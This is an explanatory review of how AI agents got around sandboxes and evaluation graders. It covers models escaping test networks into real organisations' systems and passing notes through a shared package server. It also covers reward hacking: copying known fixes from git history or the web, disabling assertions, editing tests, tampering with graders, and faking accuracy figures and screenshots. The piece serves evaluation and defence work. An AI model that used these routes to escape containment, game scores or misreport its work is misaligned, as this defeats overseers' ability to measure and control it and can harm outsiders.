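# Simple overlooked routes around AI sandboxes and evaluation harnesses

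## What a containment review checks and what counts as a mundane bypass

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs code, opens files, sends requests over a network, and uses the results to choose its next action. Developers and government institutes test agents before release, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain the model's actions. A containment review checks, before or between test runs, whether the sandbox and the software around it contain the model as their designers claim. Since 2024, testers have published many cases in which containment failed, and the routes the models took were often mundane, such as a network path that nobody had closed or a password that many programs shared.

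An early case, from September 2024, appears in the system card for OpenAI's o1 models (OpenAI, 2024). A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model. The case involved a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model must find a hidden string, the flag, on another machine. The model was a version of o1-preview without the extra safety training that the released version received. It was supposed to find and exploit a weakness in the other machine's software, but a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure kept that machine from starting, which made the exercise impossible to complete as intended. While looking for the missing machine, the model found a management service, the program that starts and stops the test machines, which a misconfiguration had left within reach. It used that service to get the flag without exploiting the weakness.

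OpenAI called this reward hacking, earning a score or reward by a route the designers did not intend. It also called the behaviour benign, like the troubleshooting expected of a systems administrator, and noted that the security of its infrastructure did not depend on the layer that had failed. Still, when the model could not reach its goal, it gathered more access and used that instead, which OpenAI saw as something safety researchers had long predicted.

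Far more serious cases followed in 2026. In July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models, also under test, had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

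### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and a criterion for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. Any sufficiently capable agent that follows the instructions should be able to pass the task. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes, because this proves both that a solution exists and that the scoring accepts it. The o1 exercise presumably had a solution as designed, but it had none when the test was run.

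The tools are whatever the model can use to act, and the sandbox is where those actions take place. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes three kinds of isolation that a sandbox can provide. Tooling isolation limits what the model can do, such as whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from breaking out onto the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls what it can reach elsewhere, including the internet. A sandbox can provide strong isolation of one kind and none of another.

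The evaluation harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, runs it, records what it does and scores the result. (Many people also use "harness" for a different program, the one that turns a bare model into an agent.) In AISI's design, the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so everything that happens inside results from a request the harness passed on. The harness should start every trial from a clean environment, because one attempt can otherwise leave something behind that helps or hinders the next.

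Within the harness, the grader turns the model's output into a score or, during training, into a reward. Passing should require solving the problem, which depends partly on keeping the agent away from the grader. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, does this by grading in a separate environment. While the agent works, its container (a lightweight isolated environment) can reach only a relay to the model. When the agent has finished, the harness collects its files and grades them elsewhere, so the agent can reach neither the grader nor the reference answers. The grader may still accept bad work, even if the agent cannot tamper with it.

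The last item to check is the transcript, the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. It should let a person work out afterwards how the model got its score. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

### What makes a bypass mundane

A mundane bypass is a way around a boundary, a grader or a task rule that uses access already present when the run begins and requires no zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. The o1 case easily meets both conditions, because the management service was open and the model used it for the kind of thing such services do.

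In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Claude's exit from the sandbox was just as clearly a mundane bypass. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic itself contrasted Claude, which went out by "an open path", with OpenAI's models, which had exploited a novel vulnerability to escape. Claude's later break-ins to organisations' systems fit the category a little less neatly. It used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, but in places it also exploited flaws in the organisations' own applications, so the break-ins were unsophisticated rather than mundane in the strict sense. The flaws were of a well-known type that the owners had evidently not noticed.

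OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 through a zero-day in a server inside the research environment, which was clearly not a mundane bypass. Another episode from the same investigation shows why both tests are needed. Agents took over the machine they were running on by exploiting a publicly known flaw in its operating system. The vulnerability was not new, but the agents did not have that access until they exploited it, so this was not a mundane bypass either.

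Some chains combine mundane bypasses with exploits, so it makes more sense to apply the tests to each link than to a whole incident. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for a package mirror, an internal server that hands out copies of public software so that the sandbox doesn't have to contact the internet. In May 2026 agents began using the server to leave notes for one another "without exploiting a vulnerability", in OpenAI's words, which makes that link mundane. In late June agents combined the same shared credential with a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the server, which was an exploit. A reviewer who had asked why so many workloads carried one credential, and what else it allowed them to do, might have caught the note-passing in advance but would very likely have missed the flaw.

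The definition does not depend on what the model believed or wanted, which is useful because accounts of that can change. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later, fuller assessment. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. On either account, the path was open, and a check of the network before the run could have found it.

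### Two definitions of cheating

Bypasses that affect a score have their own literature, which calls them cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its old transcripts for examples. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports the results and proposes a definition. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement.

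CAISI divides cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gains access during the test to information that gives away the answer, such as a walkthrough that a competitor posted online after the original contest. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring system without doing the intended task. In CAISI's coding example, the evaluator wants the model to fix a fault in a program, but the grader checks whether the program passes certain tests, and the model can make it pass without fixing the fault.

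None of this requires breaking an explicit rule. On the study's background page, NIST uses the evaluator's intent as the criterion, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome. The reason is practical, since a model that finds the answer online gets a score that no longer reflects the skill being tested, whether or not the prompt forbade looking. This also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions will score worse than one that doesn't.

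AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* instead defines cheating by the model's conduct. It counts as cheating any action that is out of scope for the task, or that the rules explicitly disallow, if the model takes it to reach its goal through a shortcut, workaround or other unintended solution. The label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. This definition overlaps heavily with CAISI's, but the two lead to different counts. CAISI's headline percentages cover only successful solutions, because a failed attempt does not distort the measurement. AISI counts attempts, and found them in every model that it tested for the behaviour. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

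AISI also supplied the case that is hardest for any definition to classify. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no model escaped its sandbox. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The agents therefore bypassed no barrier and broke no written rule, but their actions were out of scope under AISI's own definition. It seems fair to count them as a bypass of a task rule, although AISI had assumed that rule without stating it.

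Surprises at the other end may not be cheating at all. OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that its models solved most of the security challenges they completed through shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one, a simple programming technique replaced an advanced one, though the model still had to do some hacking. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking test, found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, but failed the test as written. Whether a shortcut spoils the measurement depends on what the evaluators wanted to know, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that.

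### Three kinds of harm

The most common harm is a wrong score. Developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and a model that looked up its answers will seem more capable than it has shown itself to be. If someone notices, the evaluators can usually correct the score by discarding the run, repairing the task and testing again.

A training reward for the wrong behaviour is harder to undo. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards, so the grader's scores shape its later behaviour. OpenAI found examples of misplaced rewards when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the setup to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media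 post a particular time stamp, which the interface did not allow. It discovered that its browser already ran with full administrator rights and used them to change the time. The model was also rewarded in cases like this one. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of a training run that fed into the main model behind the incident. This is consistent with the model having learned the behaviour from the rewards, but doesn't quite prove it. Anthropic looked for a similar origin for its own models' biased reasoning and found no single cause. It did find instances of that reasoning in training runs, but their rate did not rise as training went on.

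A bypass can also harm outsiders who never agreed to take part in a test, and rescoring the results cannot undo that harm. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, 15 real systems downloaded and ran a malicious software package that Claude had published as part of its exercise. In AISI's case, the attempts to harm outsiders failed, but AISI concedes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on the vigilance of people who didn't know they were dealing with an AI under test.

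One fault can cause more than one of these harms. An open network path may lead to a published answer as easily as to somebody's database, and a reviewer usually cannot tell beforehand which the model will find. It is more useful to look for the faults themselves, and the published cases suggest five checks:

1. Whether the answer is within the model's reach, in a leftover file, in the history of a code project or on the public web.
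2. Whether a submission can earn the score without the work.
3. Whether the boundary exists. Anthropic's prompt described a closed network, and for months nobody confirmed that there was one.
4. What the permitted services can carry besides their intended traffic, as when a server for software packages carried notes between agents.
5. Whether the task can be solved as intended. The o1 exercise would have failed this check before the model took a single action.

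## Checking whether the answer is within the model's reach

Writing a hard, realistic test from scratch takes a lot of expert time, so most evaluators reuse existing problems. A coding benchmark asks the model to fix a bug that someone reported in an open-source program, and a security benchmark uses puzzles from a finished hacking contest. Somebody has already solved these problems, so evaluators know a solution exists and have something to score against. But that solution is also stored somewhere, so a reviewer has to find out whether the model can get to it.

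The fix for a software bug usually exists in several places. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, stores a program as a series of snapshots called commits, and one of them contains the fix. The project later publishes a release that includes it. The test machine may have a newer version of the program installed. The fix and the discussion around it also stay on the public web, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. For contest puzzles, competitors' write-ups contain the answers.

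Evaluators sometimes leave the answer where the model can find it. CAISI discovered that its agents had found a flag for Cybench, a benchmark of old capture-the-flag exercises, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reports on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes such leaks as the most widespread problem in its training environments. Sixty environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback text, in metadata attached to a tool's result or in an error message. In forecasting and trading tasks, *Avalon-M1* also treats any data from after the agent's first decision as a leak.

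### The SWE-bench Verified leak

The best-known case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets a description of a real bug and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed. It never sees the tests used to judge its own fix.

The designers had set each repository back to the right moment, but the code they trusted to hide everything later was insufficient. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains why this is an easy mistake to make. Resetting a repository changes which snapshot is shown but deletes nothing. The later commits stay in Git's storage until a separate clean-up discards them, and by default that clean-up spares recent commits and any that Git's own logs still mention. Somebody inspecting the files would have seen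 only the old code, even though the fix was still in storage.

In 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, posted an issue titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation" on the benchmark's GitHub page. It showed a model reading later changes to the code it was supposed to repair. The designers called this a classic bug and patched it. They thought it had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. If so, years of clean results from older models were very weak evidence that the answer was out of reach.

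The patch removed later history from the benchmark's images, which are ready-made copies of the test environment that evaluators download. A further clean-up followed in early 2026. Neither change fixed the images people had already downloaded. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of agent software, reports that the image-building code it used cleaned only Python repositories. SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark in other programming languages, therefore still contained the reference fixes, and some task descriptions included reference numbers that helped agents find the fixes.

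OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, but mostly for other reasons. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, and every leading model it tried could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Those models had seen the answers in training, which sealing the sandbox can't prevent. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI on which it had found much less memorisation. However, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the public containers for SWE-Bench Pro also included later history. Evaluators who followed OpenAI's advice reduced contamination from training, but may well have left answers where models could find them during the test.

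### How often models take the answer

The first official counts were small. CAISI searched its old records and found three successful Cybench solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5, and one by OpenAI's o3, that came from answers or walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified it found two, both by o3, which had looked at newer versions of the code. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. It also saw Claude Opus 4 viewing later commits, though never the one with the fix. People confirmed every reported case, but the counts are lower bounds because the software that searched the records could have missed others. On most of its benchmarks, CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare, but attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common.

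Later counts on coding tasks are far higher. The most detailed comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own coding models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that Cursor built to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, at the model's highest effort setting. The agent saw the task and the whole run, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix for 63% of its successful solutions. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history.

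One of Jain's examples shows that a small clue can prompt a model to search for an existing answer. The task involved a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool, but the test machine had a version of jq that already included the fix. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the results, since it competes with the companies whose models it tested and uses the post to argue for private benchmarks like its own. But the largest gap in the study was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and Jain says plainly that the model's ordinary SWE-Bench Pro score isn't reliable, which makes the figures somewhat easier to trust.

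Models show the same habit during training. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of office and programming work, including tasks that required building a complete software feature. In one early run, models exploited exposed copies of the solution in 12.33% of all attempts at these feature tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These figures imply that attempts using a copy were about five times as likely to earn a reward as other attempts, so the training rewarded models for searching for copies.

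Gui gave models 20 difficult tasks in a sandbox with no network, no later repository history and very few installed packages. Although there was no answer to find, nearly every model tried to recover one on at least some tasks. Most began honestly, turned to the repository's history when they got stuck, and then searched more widely through the machine. One DeepSeek model wrote that it seemed to be in a benchmark and guessed that whoever set it up might have left the fix in storage. Gui thinks models learn this shortcut in training environments that leak answers. The Maco-RL figures fit that explanation, but it remains an interpretation because Gui did not examine how any of the models had been trained.

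Two studies also disagree about Claude Opus 4.8. Gui ran it 60 times, found nothing that looked like cheating, and concluded that recent Claude models had overcome the problem. Jain's audit of the same model found retrieval in most of its successes. But Gui's agents had no web access and could only read and plan, and the two studies used different tasks and instructions. Jain also notes that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. It seems safer to treat these rates as describing a model in a particular setup than as a fixed trait of the model.

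### What retrieval does to a score

When Cursor isolated the history and restricted the web, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a smaller drop than one might expect if 63% of successes came from retrieval.

SWE-Bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks, so Cursor's 731 runs were presumably one per task. A score of 87.1% means the model succeeded on about 637 tasks, and it retrieved the fix in 63% of those, or about 401. Of the other 330 tasks, it solved 236 without retrieving the fix and failed 94. In the sealed environment, it solved 73.0% of the tasks, or about 534. Even if those included all of the other 330, the model must have solved at least 204 of the 401 tasks where it had previously retrieved the fix, which is just over half. If it instead solved the same 236 as before and failed the same 94, it solved 298 of the 401, or roughly three quarters.

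So the model could probably have produced most of the retrieved answers anyway. This assumes that the auditing agent classified the runs correctly and that the 87.1% and the 63% describe the same runs. It also treats two single runs as representative, though a model often passes a task on one run and fails it on the next. Sealing the sandbox may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, in which case the true share of answers the model could have produced is higher. The calculation also doesn't separate fixes the model worked out from fixes it remembered from training, since it can produce either in a sealed sandbox.

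How often a model retrieves the answer is different from how much retrieval inflates its score. Reviewers can measure the retrieval rate by reading transcripts, but to measure the inflation they have to run the test again with the answer removed, as several groups have done.

| Model | Benchmark | What the testers closed | Points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | History and web | 20.7 | Jain |
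| Opus 4.8 (max effort) | SWE-Bench Pro | History and web | 14.1 | Jain |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | History and web | Under 1 | Jain |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | History | 6.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | History | 3.3 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Opus 4.7 (max effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | History and web | 4.3 | Jain |
| Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Multilingual | History | 8.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |

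The results for Opus 4.6 are hard to reconcile. Jain closed more routes than Gupta and colleagues did but saw almost no change. In *DeepSWE*, a talk for the data company Datacurve, Shi (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from history in 25% of the runs his team examined. That is more consistent with the larger drop. But Shi also reports no such attempts by GPT models, and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points when Gupta and colleagues removed the history. Some of this may be noise. *Claw-SWE-Bench*, for example, ran each model only once before and once after the clean-up, although none of its eight models scored higher afterwards.

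A few points can change the rankings considerably when models have similar scores. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. With the answers removed, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting moves from fifteenth place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last. Anyone choosing a model from the original table would have been choosing partly on its ability to look up answers.

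### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious repair is to trim the history, but evaluators differ on how much to cut. The research group Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it removes everything after the date of the original fault report each time it starts a container. Cursor goes further, replacing the whole history with a single snapshot and restoring the original only for scoring. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a nonprofit unrelated to CAISI), describes much the same repair. A single snapshot is probably easier to verify, but it also removes the older commits, which engineers read to learn why code looks the way it does. CAIS also warns that the official images in the public registry it worked with may remain unpatched, and that its own fixes may be incomplete.

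Some agents come with tools that their testers cannot fully restrict. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) therefore searches the record after each run and counts a success as a failure if the agent used either of two common commands for reading history. This check is easy to run and needs no change to the environment, but it treats an agent that read the old history for background the same as one that copied the fix.

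Trimming leaves the other copies on the machine. The training team behind *Maco-RL* found its models recovering code from build folders, package archives, software caches and a second copy of the source in a neighbouring directory. Its list of removals makes a reasonable starting point for a review:

- history that exposes the fix
- files left over from building the software
- installed copies of the project that the model is working on
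- parallel directories that hold the same source code

The team also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that agents could not alter them. The paper does not report how often models found an answer after the removals. The main drawback of the clean-up is the labour, because every project leaves its leftovers in different places, but removing too much can also spoil a task. One of Gui's tasks involved a fault in how a program gets built, and looking through the installed packages was part of the job.

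Even after the machine has been cleaned, a model may be able to find the answer on the web. *Avalon-M1* gives the clearest evidence that scrubbing the history is not enough. In one audit of a training set called OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub after the team had scrubbed the history. Evaluators have tried several kinds of restriction. CAIS blocks a handful of GitHub addresses. Cursor denies all network access by default and then permits a list of package registries, which Jain calls a best-effort control. *Avalon-M1* sets rules for individual hosts and types of request, and tightens them after setup but before the agent's first command, so that the environment can download what it needs without giving the model the same access. Denying access by default is better when the task allows it, because a blocklist covers only the sites its author thought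 of.

Web restrictions can also hide useful information from the agent. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges that some task descriptions contain links and images that explain the fault, which an agent without web access may never see. Its testers accepted this because they judged the risk of a leak to be worse. If a score drops after web access is restricted, the drop therefore doesn't measure cheating alone.

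Trimming, removal and blocking all try to hide an answer that exists. Writing tasks that have no published answer is more thorough, but a task can be new and still have one. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automatically collects a continuous supply of recent tasks from GitHub, with more than 21,000 in its first public set. Fresh tasks help against memorisation, because a model cannot have trained on a fix that did not yet exist, but the fixes are still on the web. When the *Avalon-M1* team examined a successor set, SWE-rebench V2, fetching over the network accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards.

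Datacurve has people write the tasks for its DeepSWE benchmark from scratch. Epoch AI, which republishes the benchmark's results, notes that nobody submits the solutions to the public projects and that agents work without internet access. According to Shi, the writers are often maintainers of the projects involved, and they compete to produce good tasks. Even so, Datacurve later added history trimming and moved the grader to a separate environment. Datacurve earns its money from training data, so it has an interest in showing that good data is expensive, but the expense is real. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, compared with 731 in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and Shi admits that its long assignments underrepresent everyday debugging and refactoring. OpenAI, which has also turned to privately written tests, calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

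Repairing an existing benchmark is a middle option that takes less work. According to Gui, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, also from 2026, does this by removing leftover Git data, hidden tests and other revealing metadata.

### Looking up an answer when no rule forbids it

Many of the models in these studies had web access and a repository with its history intact, and were not told to avoid either. It is debatable whether they did anything wrong by looking up an existing fix, since the prompt asked for a repaired program and they supplied one. A competent engineer who found a bug in a popular program would also check whether somebody had already fixed it, and an employer would be annoyed if they spent a day writing the same fix again.

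CAISI answers that the task is meant to represent a situation in which nobody has solved the problem yet, so an engineer could not look up the solution. Under CAISI's definition, looking it up counts as cheating even if no rule forbids it. Jain takes a similar view but is more relaxed about the tools themselves, because some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, and searching is part of that skill. Jain thinks evaluators should decide whether they want to test that skill, build the environment accordingly and report what they did.

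Gui instead tries to judge honesty by the model's conduct. Browsing the full history with a routine command counts as honest, even if a later commit turns up, because engineers do the same. Remembering the fix from training also counts as honest, since the model had that knowledge before the run began. Deliberately looking through later commits for the fix counts as dishonest, and Gui treats it as more serious when the model searches parts of the storage or the machine that it would never need for ordinary work. This matches most people's intuitions fairly well, but reviewers must infer the model's purpose from a list of commands, and they could easily disagree about the milder cases. The approach also excuses memorised answers, which distort the score just as much as retrieved ones.

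It helps a containment review to judge the score separately from the model's conduct. A score that counts answers the model found together with those it worked out is wrong for most purposes, and evaluators should correct it even if the model did nothing objectionable. Whether the run also reflects badly on the model depends largely on what the model had been told. Looking up a fix on an open network when no instruction forbids it shows resourcefulness and perhaps some indifference to the purpose of the test. Doing so after reading a clear prohibition is more worrying, because it shows that the model will break a rule to pass. Evaluators who never state the rule cannot tell whether their model would break it. Stating the rule may also reduce the problem. Gui cites earlier audits which found that models were less likely to try forbidden routes when the prompt named them, but that cutting off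 the network did not stop models from trying.

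## Checking whether a score can be earned without doing the work

Because a grader can't directly check whether a model did the work, it checks for something the work should leave behind, such as passing tests or a server that has stopped responding, and the evaluators infer the rest. That inference can fail in very simple ways. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Westley Weimer presented in 2013, in which GenProg, an early system that evolved its own code, had to sort a list. The grader checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg returned an empty list, which can't be out of order.

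Today's models find gaps of the same kind, and removing every copy of the answer from the sandbox does nothing to close them.

### Where graders go wrong

Most coding benchmarks score a submission by running tests, short programs that feed it an input and compare its output with the expected one. A model that can read the tests can write code that returns the right values only for those inputs, and one that can edit the tests can change what counts as a pass. CAISI caught several models editing the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits never worked because the harness restored the original files before grading.

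That simple repair didn't help with OpenAI's o4-mini. In one task, the model had to fix a fault that triggered an assertion, a line that halts a program when something has gone wrong. It disabled the assertion, which was part of the program rather than the tests, and passed. CAISI found five cases of a model passing a task by removing checks or adding code tailored to the tests, all from o4-mini. Hamin and Edelman give the rate as 0.2%, averaged across five models. The rate for o4-mini alone was about 1%.

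A check can also be too weak to distinguish a real solution from a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, the model has to exploit a specific known vulnerability on a target server, and the grader checks the server for an effect the exploit should cause, such as going offline. Some models caused the effect without exploiting the vulnerability, in one case by sending the server junk data until it stopped responding. CAISI found such successes in at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench runs, a far higher rate than it reported for its other benchmarks.

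Some scoring code accepts a model's account of what it did without verifying it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. The checker looked for three figures in the report and for a saved model file, but it never opened the file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and saved an empty file. A second, hidden check recomputed the results and exposed the fake. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* (secureainow) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found an agent that presented a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished the job. Recomputing a result is safer than reading it from a report, though it usually takes more work.

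When the grader shares an environment with the model's code, that code can interfere with the grading. METR documented this in June 2025, mainly with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to R&D World's summary, the models inspected the running grading program and replaced parts of it. On some tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the model could see the scoring function and gamed the score in up to 100% of runs. Thaman notes that METR also saw o3 gaming timed measurements.

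METR also tried rewording the prompt, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an added plea not to cheat, 70% with a plea not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended. Some of this spread is probably noise, but no wording in the table brought the rate below 70%. In the audits that Gui cites, a prompt helped when it named the forbidden route. METR's prompts were all general, which may explain part of the difference.

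### Sakana AI's corrected speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana said the system could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster, but outsiders who checked them couldn't confirm the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

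Sakana had tested its system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists several of the benchmark's faults. One is that KernelBench ran the reference solution before the submission, so a submission could pick up the correct answer the reference had just computed. That sounds a lot like the exploit Sakana described.

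Other tasks had a plainer problem, which was that the correct answer could be the same for every input. One asks for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of *n* numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the answer is always 1/*n*. Another subtracts 2 from each input and replaces any negative result with zero. If the grader draws its inputs at random from between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero. A program that ignores its input and returns a constant passes both tasks and runs very fast. A reviewer could have found both faults in minutes by submitting such a program.

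Sakana's researchers later re-examined the benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. When the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable faults, the average fell to 1.49. Some individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The lower average is still a useful gain, but it covers only the remaining tasks and doesn't show what speedup kernels that did the required work would have achieved on the others.

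Their replacement harness tests each kernel with several kinds of input and starting state, and measures its running time in more than one way. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes repairs to the original harness, including more varied random tests, and thanks METR and Sakana AI, among others, for helping to expose the weaknesses.

### What later models do

The models in METR's 2025 account are now old, but better graders have not solved the problem. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

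METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about these results before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

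Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to secureainow, 16% of the successful runs on the study's hardest tasks involved cheating. Rogero adds that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

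It's less clear whether stronger models cheat more in general. Rogero's survey finds that Cursor's results mostly suggest they do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench's results also mostly suggest this, except for Claude models, but the SpecBench benchmark found that more capable models cheated less.

### Two experiments with the gap left open

Counts from ordinary benchmarks depend partly on which gaps the benchmark has. Two experiments instead give every model the same gaps and record what it does with them.

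Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They gave each agent a folder with the problem, a template for the solution, most of the tests and a script for running them. The agent had ten minutes and could read or edit anything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Code that returns memorised answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones.

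Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Either several answers were valid and the grader accepted only one, or some of the tests contradicted the problem statement. The results for three commercial coding agents were:

| Agent and model | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Modified the tests, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solution, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
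|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 0% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 22.2% |

A heuristic solution works for many inputs without solving the problem in general, for example by returning zero whenever the input is large. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but don't call it reward hacking, since it might be an honest best effort. Hidden tests don't always expose heuristic solutions. On one problem, three of Claude Code's passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests were poorly distributed.

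Blatant hacking was rare on the clear problems but common on the ambiguous ones, though the 44.4% rate there is only four of nine problems. Some of those nine were nearly impossible to pass honestly, so the rate reflects the grader as much as the agents.

The researchers also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup. The hacking rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but there was no significant trend overall. They warn that even this fall might be misleading, because a stronger model solves more of a fixed set of problems honestly and its hacking may have shifted to harder ones.

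Thaman's experiment gives that warning some support. It covers 13 models and four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing records from scattered files. Thaman planted no exploits but, following common practice, left grading scripts and metadata where the agent could read them. In one run, o3 had to search a large log for certain entries. It found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers in two steps, while searching the log takes about eight. The answers were correct, so the score alone would have looked normal.

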